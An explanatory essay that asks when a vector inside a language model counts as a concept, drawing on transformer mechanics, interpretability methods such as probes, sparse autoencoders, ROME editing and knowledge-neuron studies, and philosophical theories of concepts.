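# When a vector inside a language model counts as a concept

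## What a vector in a language model is, and what "concept" can mean

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called vectors. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside such networks, have found vectors that track recognizable things or lead the model to express them, such as a country, the relation between a word and its opposite, or the Golden Gate Bridge. They often call these vectors concepts. Psychologists and philosophers used the word earlier, and they usually mean more by it than a number that rises when a topic comes up. What these vectors do and what a concept has to do are both open questions, so "candidate vector" is a useful neutral name for any direction or pattern of activity that someone proposes to call a concept.

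### How a transformer builds its vectors

Most of the research concerns transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In this example, we assume that each of the five words is one token. For each token, the transformer looks up a stored vector of $d$ numbers, called the embedding, with $d$ in the thousands for a large model. The embedding of "France" is the same in every text, so it contains no information about the rest of the sentence. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) compare it to a definition without context, useful for guesses from common word pairs such as "apple" and "pie" but little else.

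From then on each token has a running vector of its own, the residual stream. Every layer of the network reads that vector, computes an update and adds the update back in. A layer does this twice, once with a set of attention heads and once with a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. In the notation that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and leaving aside a step that rescales the vectors, layer $\ell$ computes

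$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer. Apply the formula from the bottom up, and the vector at any depth turns out to be the embedding plus the sum of everything that earlier heads and MLPs have written. That is why it makes sense to ask which component put a given vector there, or to take one component's contribution out.

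An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value from the stream at each token, multiplying by a different learned matrix for each. It scores how well the query at the current token matches the keys at that token and the ones before it, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Then it takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by one more matrix and writes the result into the current token's stream. In the France prompt, a head can bring information from the stream at "France" to the last token, "is". The same mechanism lets the vector at "bank" shift towards riverbanks when "mud" and "fish" came earlier.

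An MLP works on one token's vector at a time. It maps the vector to a larger set of hidden units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each (the original transformer sets negative values to zero), and maps the result back down to $d$ numbers. Much of the recall of stored facts seems to happen in the MLPs. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "is" by an unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities. "Paris" should get the highest one.

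### Features as directions

A list of $d$ numbers specifies a point in $d$-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is an arrow $\phi$ from the origin. The dot product $\phi^\top h(x)$ measures how far the model's vector $h(x)$, for a text $x$, extends in that direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, properties and things correspond to such directions, which interpretability researchers call features. If so, the dot product measures how strongly a property figures in the model's processing, and adding a positive multiple of $\phi$ to the residual stream pushes the output toward that property. For a property that comes in degrees, such as loudness, the value may well track the degree. But a large value along a France direction need not mean "very French". For an individual thing, Beckmann and Queloz suggest reading the value as how relevant the text makes that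 thing to predicting the next token.

The idea is appealing largely because of older work on word vectors, where the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was roughly equal to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as if the same vector represented gender in both pairs. The pattern was less consistent than this famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogies but less than 30% on a larger one.

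Lee and colleagues criticize the hypothesis as people usually state it. The strong form, that every feature is a direction, is false because GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the texts for each claim. The choice of feature can matter a lot. From the activations of a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello, simple classifiers could tell white stones from black only 62 to 75% of the time, but they could tell "my stone" from "your stone" 99% of the time.

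Two studies in the same survey found a linear relation between countries and their capitals in Llama 2 7B, but this is one of the easier cases. A third study, on GPT-J and OLMo 7B, found that relations tend to be linear when the two names often occur together in the training text. It did not find a linear relation between companies and their chief executives, whose names occur together less often. A linear result for France and its capital would therefore be weak evidence that the same holds for less famous pairs.

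The word "linear" also covers several claims. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes three: that a flat boundary can separate classes, that a property has one consistent direction, and that the vectors for simple things add up to the vector for a compound. The first can hold without the second. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes storing features along directions from being able to read them back by a linear operation. It is fair to conclude, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) does, that there is a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations to treat as the same.

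A model with a few thousand dimensions appears to represent far more than a few thousand things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is possible because feature directions are only nearly at right angles, so the space can hold many more of them than it has dimensions. In the idealized setting of *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if later layers read them linearly. But features that aren't exactly at right angles interfere with each other. If the directions for France and Belgium overlap slightly, activating one produces a weak reading on the other. This does little harm when few features are active at once, as in most text. A passage about the Eiffel Tower, for example, rarely involves quantum physics. Superposition would also explain why single neurons respond to several unrelated things,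 and why researchers look for a France direction rather than a France neuron. But it remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point to work in which neurons respond to unrelated things even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### How researchers find and test a vector

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations, such as whether the text mentions France. The weights of a linear probe define a direction, so the probe can supply a candidate vector as well as test for one. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use that information.

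A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. A penalty keeps most of the set switched off for any one text. Researchers then look at the texts that switch a direction on and give it a name, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". The name is a conjecture, and the scores researchers use to check such names can be high even on random structure. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) stresses this problem.

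Steering adds a vector to the stream while the model generates text, or holds a feature at a set strength. Beckmann and Queloz describe a case in which Anthropic's researchers fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature of Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum, and the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge. Steering vectors often come from a contrast between two sets of texts, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that they can pick up whatever else varies along with the target. For example, a "France" vector might partly represent wine if the texts about France mention wine more often than the other set does.

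In ablation, researchers remove a vector or a component and see what the model can no longer do. Other parts of the network sometimes make up for the loss, so a small effect is only weak evidence that the removed part was unused.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. For example, a researcher might replace the residual stream at "Italy" in "The capital of Italy is" with the residual stream at "France" from another run. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the patched vector carried the information that caused the change.

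Joshi and colleagues sort such methods by the claims they can support. Probes and SAEs yield associations, while ablation and patching yield the effect of an edit on the prompts tested. If an edit makes a model refuse requests, for example, we learn that changing the activations at that point changes refusal under those conditions, but not whether this is *the* mechanism of refusal or whether the effect will hold for a new kind of prompt.

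### What people mean by "concept"

Even if all these experiments were done, interpretability researchers could still disagree about what to call the result, because they use the word "concept" for different things.

For Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, a concept is not in the model at all. It is a hidden variable in the process that produced the text, such as tense, sentiment or topic, and each of its values is an attribute that a person could recognize. Their theorem connects these variables $z_1, \dots, z_k$ to the model's vector $f(x)$:

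$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(z_1 \mid x);\ \dots;\ \log p(z_k \mid x)\big] + b.$$

In words, the vector is a weighted mixture of the log-probabilities of every value of every variable, given the text. "Country under discussion" could then be a concept, with France as one of its values, and a France vector would reflect how probable that value is. The theorem assumes that the text leaves almost no doubt about the hidden variables, which is a strong assumption for real text. It also concerns the last-layer vector, which the model multiplies by its token vectors to make a prediction. Lee and colleagues object to extending earlier proofs of this form to the middle layers, where experiments tend to find the clearest directions, and their objection applies to this theorem too.

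Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, puts the concept inside the model's geometry, as a region. Each attribute $m$, such as "has feathers", has a direction $d_m$ and marks off a half-space, all the points on the positive side. A concept with the attributes $Y$ is the region where their half-spaces overlap:

$$\mathcal{R}(Y) = \{\, v : v \cdot d_m \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } m \in Y \,\}.$$

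On this view, France would be the region where "is a country", "is in Europe" and any other necessary attributes overlap, so no single vector could be the concept. An advantage of this view is that relations between concepts become relations between regions. Adding "can hunt" to the attributes of a bird shrinks the region, so the region for eagles lies inside the region for birds. The evidence is weaker than the mathematics, because Xiong had GPT-4o both list the attributes and decide which things have them, then treated the result as ground truth. The experiments use a graded version of the definition because attributes rarely separate cleanly in practice.

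Barez and colleagues distinguish concepts from features. They define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can recognize across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. A feature is a geometric structure in the model's activations that predicts the concept's presence or expression and causally affects it. A vector that meets both conditions for France is therefore a feature for France, not the concept itself, and other structures in the model may meet them too.

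Other papers do identify concepts with features inside the model. *Interpreto* (2025), which describes a software library for explaining transformers, defines concepts as interpretable computational features that the model uses. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) instead defines a concept as the human-understandable description of a pattern the model has learned. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines it as a pair consisting of a variable that the model computes with and a card for human readers, which gives a label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words. The France vector is therefore a concept under the first definition but only one half of a concept under the third. Philosophers distinguish a vehicle, the item that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. Some of these definitions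 name a vehicle, and some name something closer to a content.

In psychology, a concept is usually a mental representation that people use to sort things and to apply what they know about one case to another. For example, someone who classes an unfamiliar animal as a bird expects it to lay eggs. Psychologists also use the word for the information a person draws on when sorting and inferring, such as an idea of a typical bird, memories of particular birds, or a rough theory of what makes something a bird. A person's concept of France would be a single representation in the first sense and a collection of information about France in the second.

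Philosophers mostly agree that concepts are the building blocks of thoughts (Margolis and Laurence, 2023, "Concepts", Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but they disagree about what concepts are. One camp takes them to be mental representations. For example, if Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, she can infer that Dave is taller than Ben. This camp explains the inference by saying that her beliefs have parts, which represent the people and the relation, and that these parts recombine much as words do, in what Jerry Fodor called a language of thought. Gareth Evans made free recombination a condition on having concepts. Another camp holds that concepts are abilities, so that having the concept of a cat is being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Michael Dummett argued for this view on the grounds that a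 mental item standing for cats would itself need interpreting, and so would explain nothing. The usual reply is that abilities alone make it hard to see how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts.

A third camp identifies concepts with meanings, which are abstract objects. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name one man under two concepts, so someone can know both names without knowing that they refer to the same person. Christopher Peacocke drew on this view to argue that one concept can have different mental representations in different people. The same point applies to language models. Two models trained separately will have different lists of numbers for France, and if there is one concept of France, it cannot be both lists. Defenders of mental representations answer that the lists can be two instances of one type, as two printings of "chair" are the same word, but they still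 have to explain what makes two lists instances of the same type.

A vector could be a concept if concepts are mental representations and models have them, but not if concepts are abilities, though a vector might be part of what gives a model an ability. Gottlob Frege remarked in 1892 that the word "concept" has a psychological sense, a logical sense and perhaps a confused mixture of the two, a line that Margolis and Laurence (2007) use as the epigraph to *The Ontology of Concepts*. In their encyclopedia entry, they doubt that distinguishing the senses would end the dispute, because the camps disagree about what explains thinking and not just about labels. Others treat "concept" as a theoretical term with several good definitions.

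### The France vector

Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and researchers find a direction in its middle layers that is active at the token "France" in that prompt. We will call this direction the France vector. We could ask six questions about whether it is a concept.

1. Retrieval: does the vector, as a cue, bring up what the model has stored about France, such as the name of the capital?
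2. Detection: is the vector active when a text concerns France, and inactive when it does not?
3. Representation: does the vector stand for France, in that the model uses it to deal with France and can also apply it by mistake?
4. Sameness: does the model use the same vector for "France", for "la France" and for "the country whose capital is Paris"?
5. Combination: can the vector join with those for other things and properties, so that a model that can process "France is cold" and "Peru is large" can also process "France is large"?
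6. Inference: is the vector available to many kinds of reasoning about France, including reasoning that has nothing to do with capitals?

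## How a vector retrieves a fact, and whether retrieval is enough

A France vector can be either the cue for retrieval or the content retrieved. When a model completes "The capital of France is", the vector is the cue, and it retrieves something that makes "Paris" likely. When a model completes "Paris is the capital of", the cue comes from "Paris", and a vector for France is the content. Retrieval can be much easier in one direction than the other, as in a phone book, where finding a number from a name takes seconds but finding a name from a number could take all day. Evidence that the France vector works as a cue therefore doesn't show whether any other cue can retrieve it.

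Either role requires only an associative mechanism, a stored link through which one pattern retrieves another, and a single matrix can implement it.

### A memory made from one matrix

Suppose we want to store three capitals. We give each country a vector of length one, called its key, and each capital a vector of length one, called its value. Multiplying a value (as a column) by its key (as a row) gives a matrix. The memory is the sum of the three matrices:

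$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top = v_{\text{Paris}}\,k_{\text{France}}^\top + v_{\text{Rome}}\,k_{\text{Italy}}^\top + v_{\text{Lima}}\,k_{\text{Peru}}^\top.$$

To look up a capital, we multiply $W$ by the country's key:

$$W k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \ne j} (k_i^\top k_j)\, v_i.$$

The term $v_j$ is the right answer, and the sum is interference. The sum adds in every other capital's vector, in proportion to the overlap between its country's key and the cue. If the keys are at right angles, for example $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, there is no overlap and $W k_{\text{France}}$ is exactly $v_{\text{Paris}}$. For these three cues, the matrix returns the same answers as a table with three rows.

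Now suppose that each pair of keys has a cosine of 0.3. Then

$$W k_{\text{France}} = v_{\text{Paris}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{Rome}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{Lima}}.$$

If the capitals' vectors are at right angles to each other, this output has a dot product of 1 with Paris and 0.3 with each of the others, so choosing the highest score still gives Paris. If the capitals' vectors also overlap by 0.3, the scores become 1.18 for Paris and 0.69 each for Rome and Lima, and the margin falls from 0.7 to 0.49. Applying a threshold before adding up the values helps a lot. We compare the cue with each key, subtract 0.3 from each result and set anything negative to zero, which leaves weights of 0.7, 0 and 0 on the three capitals. The nonlinear function in an MLP can filter in this way, which is one reason Beckmann and Queloz think models can tolerate overlapping features.

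The memory also produces an output for cues that nobody stored. A slightly distorted France key still returns mostly Paris. But if the keys are at right angles and the cue is one part France and two parts Italy, the output is $v_{\text{Paris}} + 2v_{\text{Rome}}$, which gives Rome more weight even if the question was about France.

The memory works in only one direction, from country to capital. Multiplying $W$ by the Paris vector returns nothing useful unless that vector resembles one of the country keys. Multiplying by the transposed matrix $W^\top$ would turn Paris into France, but a transformer has no step that does this.

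### Key-value memories in transformers

An MLP has nearly the same form. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write it, without constant terms, as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i,$$

where $f$ is the nonlinear function. Each hidden neuron $i$ has a key, the weights with which it reads the residual stream, and a value, the vector that it writes back. (These are different from the keys and values of attention heads, despite the names.)

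*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes, citing work from 1972, that any linear map can count as an associative memory. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that a linear layer trained by gradient descent can always be written as a store of key-value pairs, because training changes the layer by adding products of error signals and inputs. Because this form is so common, the important questions are which inputs activate the keys and what the values contribute.

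Geva and colleagues studied what activates the keys in a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons in each MLP. They sampled ten keys per layer and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key, and 3.6 on average. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface patterns, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In higher layers, more keys responded to topics, such as television shows.

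To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the unembedding matrix and ranked the tokens by score. In the upper layers, the top token matched the actual next token in the key's strongest example up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of texts the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron in it. So even in this small model, a layer rarely worked like a lookup table in which one key retrieves one value. Even so, researchers still use the key-value interpretation, as in the 2025 paper *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*.

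A value need not contain anything we would call a fact. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a matrix that stores how often each word follows each other word:

$$W_F = \sum_{v}\sum_{u} \log \pi(u \mid v)\; w_U(u)\, w_E(v)^\top.$$

Here $w_E(v)$ is the input vector for the word $v$, $w_U(u)$ is the output vector for the word $u$, and $\pi(u \mid v)$ is the probability that $u$ comes next after $v$. If the input vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, the cue "France" returns a weighted list of the words that tend to follow it. The mechanism is the same as in the memory for capitals, but it stores word-pair frequencies instead of capitals.

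In real prompts, the cue is usually spread over several words. In "The capital of France is", no single token has a key that leads to Paris. "Capital" narrows the answer to capitals, and "France" narrows it to French things. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, studied an artificial version of this task in a transformer with one layer. Each token stands for a string of $m$ yes-or-no properties. The model is given a context of other tokens, generated from a hidden target token, and has to name the target. Tokens that share more properties with the target are more likely to appear in the context. If the target is 000, for example, the most likely context tokens are 100, 010 and 001.

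Their solution uses attention to average the context and a value matrix as the memory:

$$W_V = \sum_t e_t \Big(\sum_{t' \in N(t)} e_{t'}\Big)^{\!\top},$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$ and $N(t)$ contains the tokens that differ from it in exactly one property. The key for each token is thus the sum of its neighbors' embeddings. If the embeddings are at right angles and the context is long enough, the error can be as small as one likes. When Jiang and colleagues put this matrix into trained one-layer models in place of the learned one, accuracy did not fall significantly. And when the model had fewer dimensions than tokens, training produced embeddings that overlapped more the more properties they shared. In that setting overlap is useful, because it records which tokens are alike.

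The same theory predicts that a context full of clues for a wrong answer will bring up that answer. GPT-2 completed "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but when Jiang and colleagues added "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" in front, it switched to "Chicago". Llama 7B also switched after they repeated the sentence several times. The added sentence is true and should not change the answer, but it puts "Chicago" into the cue. All the models they tested were small and are now old, and a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions coped with "not" to some extent. Jiang and colleagues suspected that larger models have the same weakness but are harder to mislead. Even if that is wrong, the experiment shows that a model can reliably retrieve the right fact from the plain prompt while relying little on the sentence's meaning.

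### Changing one fact and watching the others

If facts are pairs of keys and values, it should be possible to change a single fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced a method for this, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP, which maps the hidden neurons back to the residual stream, as the matrix $W$ above.

Suppose we want a model to complete "The capital of France is" with "Lyon". To choose a layer, the researchers behind ROME added noise to the subject's embeddings until the model got such prompts wrong. They then patched the original activations back in, one place at a time, to see where the right answer returned. The middle-layer MLPs stood out. With a layer chosen, ROME records the input to $W$ at the last token of "France" and calls it the key $k_*$. It searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model generate "Lyon".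 Then it changes the matrix, using a formula that *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) sets out:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}, \qquad C = KK^\top.$$

The columns of $K$ are keys for other text, in practice from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives $v_*$, and $C$ limits how much the update changes the outputs for other keys. In the three-country example with overlaps of 0.3, the same update without $C$ would also shift the output for Italy, by 0.3 times the change made for France. If we compute $C$ from the three country keys, the outputs for Italy and Peru stay unchanged. A real model has far more keys than dimensions, so the update will change some other outputs, but the formula keeps those changes as small as possible.

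ROME is very good at changing the answer it targets. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues made three sets of edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, and at least 96% succeeded in every set. But someone who came to believe that Lyon was the capital of France would also change related beliefs, such as where to find the French parliament. Yao and colleagues had earlier tested whether editing methods produce such consequences. For example, if an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should place his studies in Boston instead of Dublin. The methods succeeded on about 90% of paraphrases of the edited fact but only about 50% of its consequences. Researchers now call these consequences ripple effects, and the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the paper behind RippleEdits, a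 test for them, among three core studies on finding and changing stored facts.

Niu and colleagues added tests that are closer to the original fact. In one example, they edited GPT-2 XL to complete "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer". The edit worked for that prompt, but the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". In another, they changed the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome. The edited model still described Ottawa as the capital of "Canada's federalist system of government", which is hard to reconcile with the edit. It also continued with Italy when given Rome as a capital, though this is weaker evidence because one city could be the capital of two countries. In their larger tests, too, success was much lower for synonyms and reversed statements than for the edited statement itself.

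Because the matrix works in only one direction, we would expect trouble with reversed statements. The paper that introduced ROME reports that changing Seattle's landmark for prompts that start from Seattle does not change it for prompts that start from the Space Needle, so changing both takes two edits. Ordinary training can leave a similar gap, known as the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" from text fails to produce A when given B. The gap would probably never show for France and Paris, since the training text contains both orders many times. It matters more for obscure facts that appear in only one order. For those, a vector could work well as a cue even though the model could not retrieve it as content.

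Failed edits show that a retrieved fact *can* stand alone, but they are weaker evidence that facts usually do. A model that learned about Canada from thousands of sentences may have stored the link to Ottawa in many forms, in both directions, and ROME overwrites only one of them. The contradictions afterwards could come from the edit rather than from how the model originally stored the fact. GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B are also several generations behind current models, so these experiments don't establish how isolated facts are in a model from 2026.

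Editing a model also differs from editing a table because the facts in a model share the same weights. An edit can fail to reach the facts that follow from it and still do a little damage to unrelated ones, whereas rewriting a thousand rows of a table leaves the other rows intact. According to the more recent *Memory in Large Language Models*, a corrected version of ROME prevents the sudden collapse that a long series of edits used to cause, but performance on other tasks still declines slowly as the edits add up.

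### Are the facts in the neurons?

Editing assumes that the link is stored in a particular place. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) had looked for that place among individual MLP neurons. It treats a fact as a triple, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa), and searches for the few neurons that matter most to it. The search gradually raises a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value and adds up the effect on the probability of the right answer. It typically finds two to five neurons per fact. Suppressing these "knowledge neurons" made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. The paper left open whether a model can use the stored knowledge for anything else, such as reasoning.

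Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, an older transformer that fills in missing words, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely, as it should if the neuron represents grammatical number. But it also made "scattered" less likely, even though "scattered" can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". "Scattered" does appear more often with plurals, so the neuron seemed to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule itself.

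The interventions also had weak effects. Suppressing the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices in the grammar tests, and the method's reliability on facts ranged from 1.66% to 47.86%. Niu and colleagues concluded that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

The strongest parts of this criticism are the low reliability and the failure on synonyms. A person who knows that dentists treat toothache still knows it when someone says "tooth pain". Finding grammar and facts with the same method is a less serious problem for the original thesis, because one storage system could hold both. A defender could accept all of this and still call the stored patterns facts in some weaker sense, but the disagreement would then be about what knowledge requires, which counting neurons cannot resolve.

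Some newer editing methods are still based on the idea that neurons store facts. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), for example, starts from the hypothesis that specific neurons store a fact and become active when the model receives its subject and relation. *Darkness Visible* (2026) instead interprets its results to mean that the neurons direct the flow of information and that the fact itself arrives through attention. It repeats the search for knowledge neurons on 20 prompts in a single layer and finds eight neurons that each appear in the results for at least 16 of the prompts. If the neurons stored particular facts, the prompts about Paris, Berlin and Jupiter should have led to different ones. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero also raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points, while removing attention heads lowered it by 1.4.

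Twenty prompts and one layer are too few to overturn the earlier result, but they show that a neuron can strongly influence an answer without storing it. This dispute is about where the link between France and Paris is. It matters less for the France vector, which could be the cue for Paris wherever that link is.

### The lookup-table argument

Suppose, then, that the France vector does bring up Paris. There is a short argument that this is not enough to make it a concept:

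1. A lookup table retrieves. Given "France", it returns "Paris".
2. An entry in a lookup table is not a concept.
3. So retrieving something, or being retrieved, is not enough to make a thing a concept.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is limited. It leaves open whether the France vector is a concept for some other reason.

The first premise is hard to deny. When the keys are at right angles, the matrix for three capitals is a lookup table for those countries, and it passes any test that gives it one of them and checks the capital. One could reserve "retrieval" for a richer process, but then completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris" would no longer show that a model retrieves the fact.

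One reason to accept the second premise is that we could replace "France" with 17 and "Paris" with 42 throughout the table, and it would still work. Nothing in the table marks 17 as a country, and the entry can only be used to exchange 17 for 42. A bigger table would not obviously change this. Beckmann and Queloz mention a thought experiment from 1981, in which the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that imitates intelligence by looking up its responses in a gigantic table of memorized inputs and outputs. Its behavior might fool us, but each row still only exchanges an input for an output, as the row for France does.

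The second premise is easiest to challenge under a loose definition of "concept", such as Barez and colleagues' (a distinct and reusable unit of information). Suppose a spreadsheet has columns for capitals, currencies and languages. The label "France" at the start of its row is distinct, and we can reuse it to find three different facts, so it fits the definition. But if we call the label a concept, then spreadsheets have concepts, and learning that a language model has them would tell us very little.

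On some accounts, giving access to stored information is part of what human concepts do. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug & play devices*, holds that the concept of Paris lets a person retrieve the belief that Paris is the capital of France, although he also requires concepts to combine into thoughts. This is one reply to the argument, but it doesn't show that giving access is enough to make something a concept, since a library card also gives access to stored information. Beckmann and Queloz, who are sympathetic to the idea that models have concepts, also distinguish having the concepts from knowing the facts that connect them.

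Another difference between a link and a belief is that an associative link cannot itself be the input to another association, according to a remark by Halford and colleagues that Shea quotes. In the matrix, the fact that Paris is the capital of France exists only as the term $v_{\text{Paris}}\,k_{\text{France}}^\top$ in a sum of weights. Later layers receive the Paris vector that the matrix outputs, not the term itself. To draw a conclusion from the fact, or to mark it as doubtful, the model would therefore need an activation that represents the whole fact.

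A concept may not have to retrieve much. Someone who knows only that Tuvalu is a country can already wonder where it is. So a model's failure to name a country's capital would be poor evidence that it lacks the concept of that country.

A stronger reply is that the keys in a language model are unlike the entries in a table because they work for cues that the model has never seen. The best evidence comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, who looked for single neurons that give access to everything a model has stored about one person, place or thing. They called them entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" that neuroscientists once imagined, a brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. For each of 200 well-known names, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump" through the model Qwen2.5-7B.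 Then they ranked every MLP neuron by how strongly and steadily it responded at the end of the name:

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z},$$

where $z$ is the neuron's activation compared with its usual level on unrelated prompts. For 99% of the names, the top neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

Yona and colleagues then intervened on these neurons. Multiplying the activation of the Barack Obama neuron by −3 reduced a score for recall of facts about Obama from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. They found such selective effects for 131 of the 200 neurons. (Multiplying by −3 is harsher than removing the neuron, since it also pushes the residual stream the opposite way.)

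In another test, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave the model an average of many entities' activations at that position. When they also activated the neuron for the missing entity, the correct answer was among the model's top five next tokens for 63.3% of the questions it could answer with the name present, compared with 1.8% when they activated a neuron for some other entity. Here the vector that the neuron writes is both the content that a name retrieves and a cue for retrieving facts such as a spouse or a birthplace.

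The most important finding for the reply is that the same neuron ranked first for most misspellings of "Barack Obama", for variants of "FBI" and for "Paris" in several languages. An ordinary table would need a separate row for each spelling.

Yona and colleagues chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity, which inflates the 63.3%, and the effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models. In their list of neurons, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same neuron, and so do Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and Yona and colleagues took their measurements at that word, so some of these neurons may respond to a word more than to the thing it names.

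If the France key retrieves Paris from "France", "Frnace" and "la France" alike, it does more than a row in an ordinary table. But this doesn't show that the key responds to France and not just to similar strings. The matrix returns mostly Paris for any cue close enough to the France key, and a table with a spelling corrector could also handle "Frnace". Whether the key responds to France depends on which inputs activate it, and a test of what it retrieves cannot establish that.

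## Whether responding to a category is enough

Researchers have to look at when a France vector is active to check whether it responds to France and not just to strings like "France". Its sensitivity is the share of texts about France in which it is active, and its specificity is the share of all other texts in which it is inactive. Both measures are needed, because a vector that was always active would have a sensitivity of 100%, and one that was never active would have a specificity of 100%.

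Specificity has to be extremely high, because very few texts are about France. Suppose that one text in 10,000 is, and that the vector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. In a million texts, 100 are about France, and the vector is active in 95 of them. It is also active in 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 texts. So only 95 of its 10,094 activations, or 0.94%, are for France. With sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and a share $p$ of texts about France, the formula is

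$$P(\text{France} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}.$$

For even half of the activations to be for France, the specificity would have to be about 99.99%.

A small test can easily hide this problem. If researchers test the same vector on 500 texts about France and 500 texts on other subjects, it will be active in about 475 of the texts about France and only 5 of the others, so about 99% of its activations will look correct.

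Activation also comes in degrees, so both numbers depend on how large a value counts as active. Many researchers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, which is the probability that a random text about France gets a higher value than a random other text. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the AUROC doesn't depend on how rare texts about France are, so even when a vector has a high score, most of the texts that activate it can be about something else.

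### Coffee and coffins

SAE features are usually labeled from texts in which they are active, so it is easy to miss texts in which a feature should have been active but wasn't. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, checked some labels in Llama 3.1 8B while trying to reproduce Anthropic's work on features such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They used one SAE for each of the model's 32 layers, each with about 32,000 features labeled by another language model.

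A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" did well, with its activation rising steadily from unrelated sentences, such as one about quantum physics, to sentences plainly about coffee. A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" did badly. It was active on the token "coff", which begins both "coffee" and "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model replaced "coffin" with words like "casket". A feature with a label about Morocco was active on "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals".

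Another feature, labeled "words related to coffee", was active for "frappuccino" and "arabica" but for none of the other coffee terms in the test, so its sensitivity was very low. A feature with a label about climate change was active on 96.67% of all tokens, so it had hardly any specificity.

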